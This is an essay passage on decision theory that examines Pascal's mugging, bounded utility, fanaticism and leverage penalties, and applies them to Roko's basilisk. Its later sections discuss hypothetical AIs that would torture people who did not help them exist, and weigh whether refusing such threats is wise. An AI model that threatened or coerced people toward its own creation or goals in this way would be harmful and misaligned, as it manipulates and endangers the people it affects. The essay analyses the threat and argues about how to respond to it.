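Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate the drawback of this with a thought experiment in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten happy years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

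| Exchanges made | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each exchange looks worthwhile because it offers a much larger prize at a slightly lower probability, but someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond. A timid theory at some point refuses a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. A reckless theory gives up any certain prize for a tiny chance of a large enough one. A third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

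Someone with bounded utilities is timid, and timidity seems worst when applied to harm. Extra years of torture must matter less and less to such a person, until they hardly matter at all, though the billionth year would presumably hurt as much as the first. Suppose your utilities are bounded, 10 billion years of torture is already close to the bound, and a coin toss decides whether you are tortured. You should then agree to lengthen the torture to 10^80 years in return for one extra second of pleasure if the coin falls the other way.

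A limit on the total good or harm in the world also makes the value of helping people now depend oddly on distant events. If wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the world may already be near its upper limit, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would add almost nothing. A limit can also still favor policies that are very unlikely to help. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that an earlier generation faked the records of a happy past. If the records are true, the world is already nearly as good as it can be, so a policy that helps everyone has little value. The government might do better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the records are fake.

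Being fairly sure that utility has a limit may not be enough to protect you either. Suppose you treat uncertainty about values like any other uncertainty, and maximise expected utility across all the theories you find possible. If you also follow those theories wherever they agree, your own utility function has to be a weighted sum of theirs. If even one of those theories sets no limit on utility, the sum has no limit, however little weight it gets. Beckstead and Thomas think this may be a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently.

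### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in a 1714 letter that people treat very small probabilities as zero. Most of us already do something like this, but it is hard to turn into a rule.

Whether an outcome's probability falls below the threshold depends on how finely you describe the outcome. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger points out that he might knock Pascal out in 10 seconds and one quadrillionth of a second, or in 10 seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on. Each of these outcomes has a negligible probability, but if Pascal ignored them all, he would have no reason to step back from a man who was about to hit him.

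Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends of the range, except to break ties. The result then no longer depends on how outcomes are described, but the threshold still has strange effects. A chance of creating 10^80 good lives that falls just below it is no better than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by a few trillionths of a percent. And if the cutoff is 1 in 100,000, a threat with a probability of 1.1 in 100,000 can still justify giving in to any demand, provided the harm is large enough. Such a rule doesn't help a frightened person who can't decide whether the basilisk's probability is one in a million or one in ten thousand.

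### Making large claims less believable

Pascal had a better argument when he said that a larger promise was harder to believe. Robin Hanson suggested a reason why the probability might fall as fast as the stakes rise. If one person in a group of *N* + 1 controls the fate of the other *N*, each member should put their chance of being that person at about 1 in *N* before considering other evidence. Multiplying *N* lives by a probability of 1/*N* gives about one life, whatever *N* is, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability a leverage penalty.

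Without reasoning of this kind, assigning an extremely low starting probability looks like refusing to consider evidence. In Yudkowsky's later essay *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10^(10^100)) for five dollars, then snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. Anyone who had given the offer a probability below one in a googolplex would still have to believe it was bogus. No ordinary experience could change their mind, because a hallucination would always be a more likely explanation.

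With the leverage penalty, evidence still affects what you should do. If what you have seen is a million times more likely when the stranger is telling the truth than when he is lying, you should act as though about a million lives depended on you, even while remaining almost certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky found this state of mind odd, but he knew of no better way to set the starting probabilities.

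The penalty has a gap that matters for the basilisk. One of his readers imagined a man on television who says he speaks for our simulators and will make everyone who doesn't send him $5 suffer for an enormous number of years. Each viewer is deciding only his own fate, so a penalty based on the number of people affected doesn't apply. The penalty might be extended to moments of life, since very few moments in an immensely long life could come before the choice that settled all the rest, but that would need a separate argument.

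Pascal can also choose a formula himself. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, he says that the chance of receiving *x* days of bliss is 1 in 1,000,000 × (*x* + 1,000). The expected reward then stays below a millionth of a day, however large *x* is. The mugger answers that whenever he promises *x* days, 2^*x* colleagues will silently promise the same, so the total expected reward again grows without limit as *x* increases. Pascal puts 2^*x* into the formula too. The mugger complains that Pascal keeps inventing probabilities to reach the answer he wants, and the complaint seems fair.

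The forum discussion *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends a cruder version, which is to be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. One participant thinks refusing the mugger is obviously not irrational, and challenges anyone who disagrees to hand over a lot of cash. The participant accepts that penalising large stakes in this way would still leave some long shots worth taking.

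### Declining to name a number

If Pascal has no idea how likely the story is, perhaps he should give a range of probabilities, from zero to one in 10 quadrillion, instead of the single figure of one in 10 quadrillion. The expected value of the offer of 1,000 quadrillion days is then between zero and 100 days, and he would give up one day to accept it.

Such a range doesn't settle what Pascal should do. A permissive rule lets him keep his wallet or give it away, and it would be similarly permissive about nearly any choice that might bear on enormous stakes. Beckstead and Thomas raise this as a serious worry about imprecise probabilities. A cautious worst-case rule would still require him to give in to a threat, as it required of Dr. Evil. Hiller and Hasan's mugger adds that Pascal gives odds on everything else, so he needs some reason for not giving them here.

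In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend more modestly advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility. That is sensible when the result depends on whether a probability is one in 10 quadrillion or one in 1,000 quadrillion, since nobody can judge that by introspection. But Pascal would have to allow for estimates that are too low as well as too high.

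### Accepting the conclusion

Some philosophers think that a tiny chance of enormous value should outweigh a certain but much smaller benefit. They call this view fanaticism, which is nearly the same as what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) illustrates it with a choice between two charities. One will use $2,000 to buy bednets and is certain to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies whether minds could run on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future, and has perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. A fanatic would donate to the second charity.

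Wilkinson admits that he finds fanaticism counterintuitive. But he doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are reliable, because jurors are as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. He also argues that rejecting fanaticism has stranger implications than accepting it. For example, if you reject it, not knowing how many good lives there were in the ancient Indus Valley can make you judge a long shot better than a safe option, even though you know you would judge it no better whatever archaeologists found out.

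Russell (2021) replies in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that fanatics break the same rule. A St Petersburg gamble pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A fanatic therefore values a suitable ticket of this kind above any prize it could pay. If one such ticket is slightly better than a second, he will prefer the first, although he knows that as soon as he sees what it pays, he will wish he had taken the second.

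Russell also examines the principle that events in distant galaxies shouldn't affect which of two local gambles is better. It sounds harmless, and Beckstead and Thomas's complaint about distant events seems to rely on it. Let W be the St Petersburg gamble, with lives as the prizes. X and Y each have the same probabilities as W, but every prize is one life smaller (1, 3, 7 and so on), so W is better than either. An extra coin toss links X and Y. If it lands heads, X yields 1 life and Y yields one less than twice W's result. If it lands tails, they swap. Together, X and Y always yield twice what W does. The principle implies that running W in two galaxies is better than running X in one and Y in the other, yet both plans yield the same number of lives however the coins fall.

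A narrower principle, which covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, avoids the contradiction and can still support fanaticism, but Russell sees little independent reason to restrict the principle this way. He doesn't say whether fanaticism is true, and concludes that all the consistent views are very strange. Wilkinson has since defended a related argument in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that nobody can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality.

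Refusing to pay the mugger isn't an elementary mistake, and no one has proved that paying is one either. But calling the threat extremely unlikely is an incomplete answer when the threatened harm can be unlimited, because that answer also requires a view about value or probability that will seem odd in other cases.

### Is an opposite punisher just as likely?

The usual, simpler reply to people who worry about the basilisk is that one AI might torture everyone who failed to help it, but another might torture everyone who did, so the two possibilities cancel out.

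Let *p*1 be the probability that refusing leads to the harm, and *p*2 the probability that obeying leads to it. If the harm *D* is the same either way, obeying reduces the expected harm by

(*p*1 − *p*2) × *D*.

The expected benefit of obeying is zero only if the harm is equally likely whether you obey or refuse. Suppose its probability is one in a trillion if you refuse (*p*1) and 1% lower if you obey (*p*2). The difference is one in 100 trillion. If the harm is 10 quadrillion times as bad as the sacrifice needed to obey, the expected benefit is still 100 times as large as that sacrifice. If *p*2 is 1% higher than *p*1 instead, the same calculation implies that you should make great sacrifices to avoid obeying.

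The reply comes from an old objection to Pascal's wager, that there are many possible gods and some might punish believers in the wrong one. Yudkowsky's example is a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. He thought this objection defeated the original wager because the rewards are all infinite and so can cancel out, whereas finite stakes don't fully cancel when the probabilities differ.

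Even the original wager may be hard to answer. A 2% chance of heaven seems better than a 1% chance, although multiplying either by infinity gives infinity. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless people who accept a plausible rule for comparing gambles must always prefer the higher chance of heaven, whatever finite goods they give up for it. The many-gods objection then works only if the opposing probabilities balance exactly, like the reply to the basilisk.

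Hiller and Hasan think the possibilities on each side do balance. In their dialogue, a mysterious stranger tells Pascal that someone else in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for turning the mugger down. Pascal had not considered this because the mugger had drawn his attention only to wild possibilities that favoured paying. For every fantastic reward that might follow from paying, an equally fantastic one might follow from refusing, and Pascal has no reason to give either group more weight. It would not be a coincidence for the two probabilities to be exactly equal if his evidence favours neither side, because the relevant probabilities are the ones he should assign on that evidence.

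They don't extend this to every small risk. Stepping away from the mugger lowers the chance of a blow to the head, so those possibilities don't cancel. One reader of Yudkowsky's post gave an example where they plausibly do. Typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause vast suffering outside our simulation, but so might not typing it, and nobody avoids typing it.

The mugger's request looks different because he has said what he will do, and another reader pointed out that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan answer that someone with unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet. A liar is much more likely to ask for it, so the request is evidence against the powers. This makes the threat less credible, but it doesn't prove that the mugger is exactly as likely to do the opposite of what he says.

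There is some reason to think that *p*1 is larger for Roko's AI, because an AI that wants to exist has an obvious motive to favour the people who help it, while one that tortures its helpers is harder to explain. This is a fair point about any single AI, but several different AIs might one day exist, and helping one may hinder another. A rival could punish you for helping the wrong side. Successful humans might reward people who refused to give in, as Dave planned to do for his copies. Other extortionists might target anyone who had already shown that threats work on them. To find the sign of *p*1 − *p*2, you would need to know which minds are likely to exist, what each wants and which would really carry out a punishment.

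I doubt anyone can say.

The conclusion someone reaches after working through the possibilities will usually depend on which ones they happened to think of, and another week of thought could reverse it.

This is a good reason for most people not to act on the difference, but it doesn't help a strict maximiser of expected value who puts no limit on *D*. Such a person can't treat a difference of unknown sign as zero, and might feel bound to devote everything they have to working out which punishers are more likely. Beckstead and Thomas describe a civilisation that similarly neglects a utopia it could build because it can't become completely certain that an infinite reward is out of reach. The opposite-punisher reply works for people who think their evidence is balanced, or who have already accepted one of the limits on value or probability, along with its drawbacks.

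### How threats differ from asteroids

The calculations so far treat *p* as a fact about the world, like the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, which doesn't rise when people prepare for it. But a threatener chooses whether to make a threat and how large to make it, and he has a reason to make one only if somebody will take it seriously. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that if tiny probabilities governed his own decisions, anyone could control him by making unfounded claims with big enough numbers, and other people would learn that this worked.

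A reputation for paying would mostly attract liars, and a strict maximiser might think their $5 demands a small price for avoiding 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths. The greater danger is that it would also attract people who could carry out the harm. Paying them doesn't guarantee safety, since they may break their word or come back for more. Suppose that one genuine threatener in a hundred does the harm even after being paid. If *D* is enormous, the payments hardly matter, and refusing leads to less expected harm whenever refusers face fewer than a hundredth as many genuine threats as payers do. Making *D* larger doesn't change that fraction, because *D* multiplies the expected harm of both policies.

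As with ordinary blackmail, refusing to give in helps only against threateners who respond to how their victims behave. It doesn't help against simulators who would shut down our world because it used too many resources. They aren't trying to change anyone's behaviour, so ignoring the risk of a shutdown wouldn't reduce it, just as ignoring an asteroid wouldn't make it less likely to hit us.
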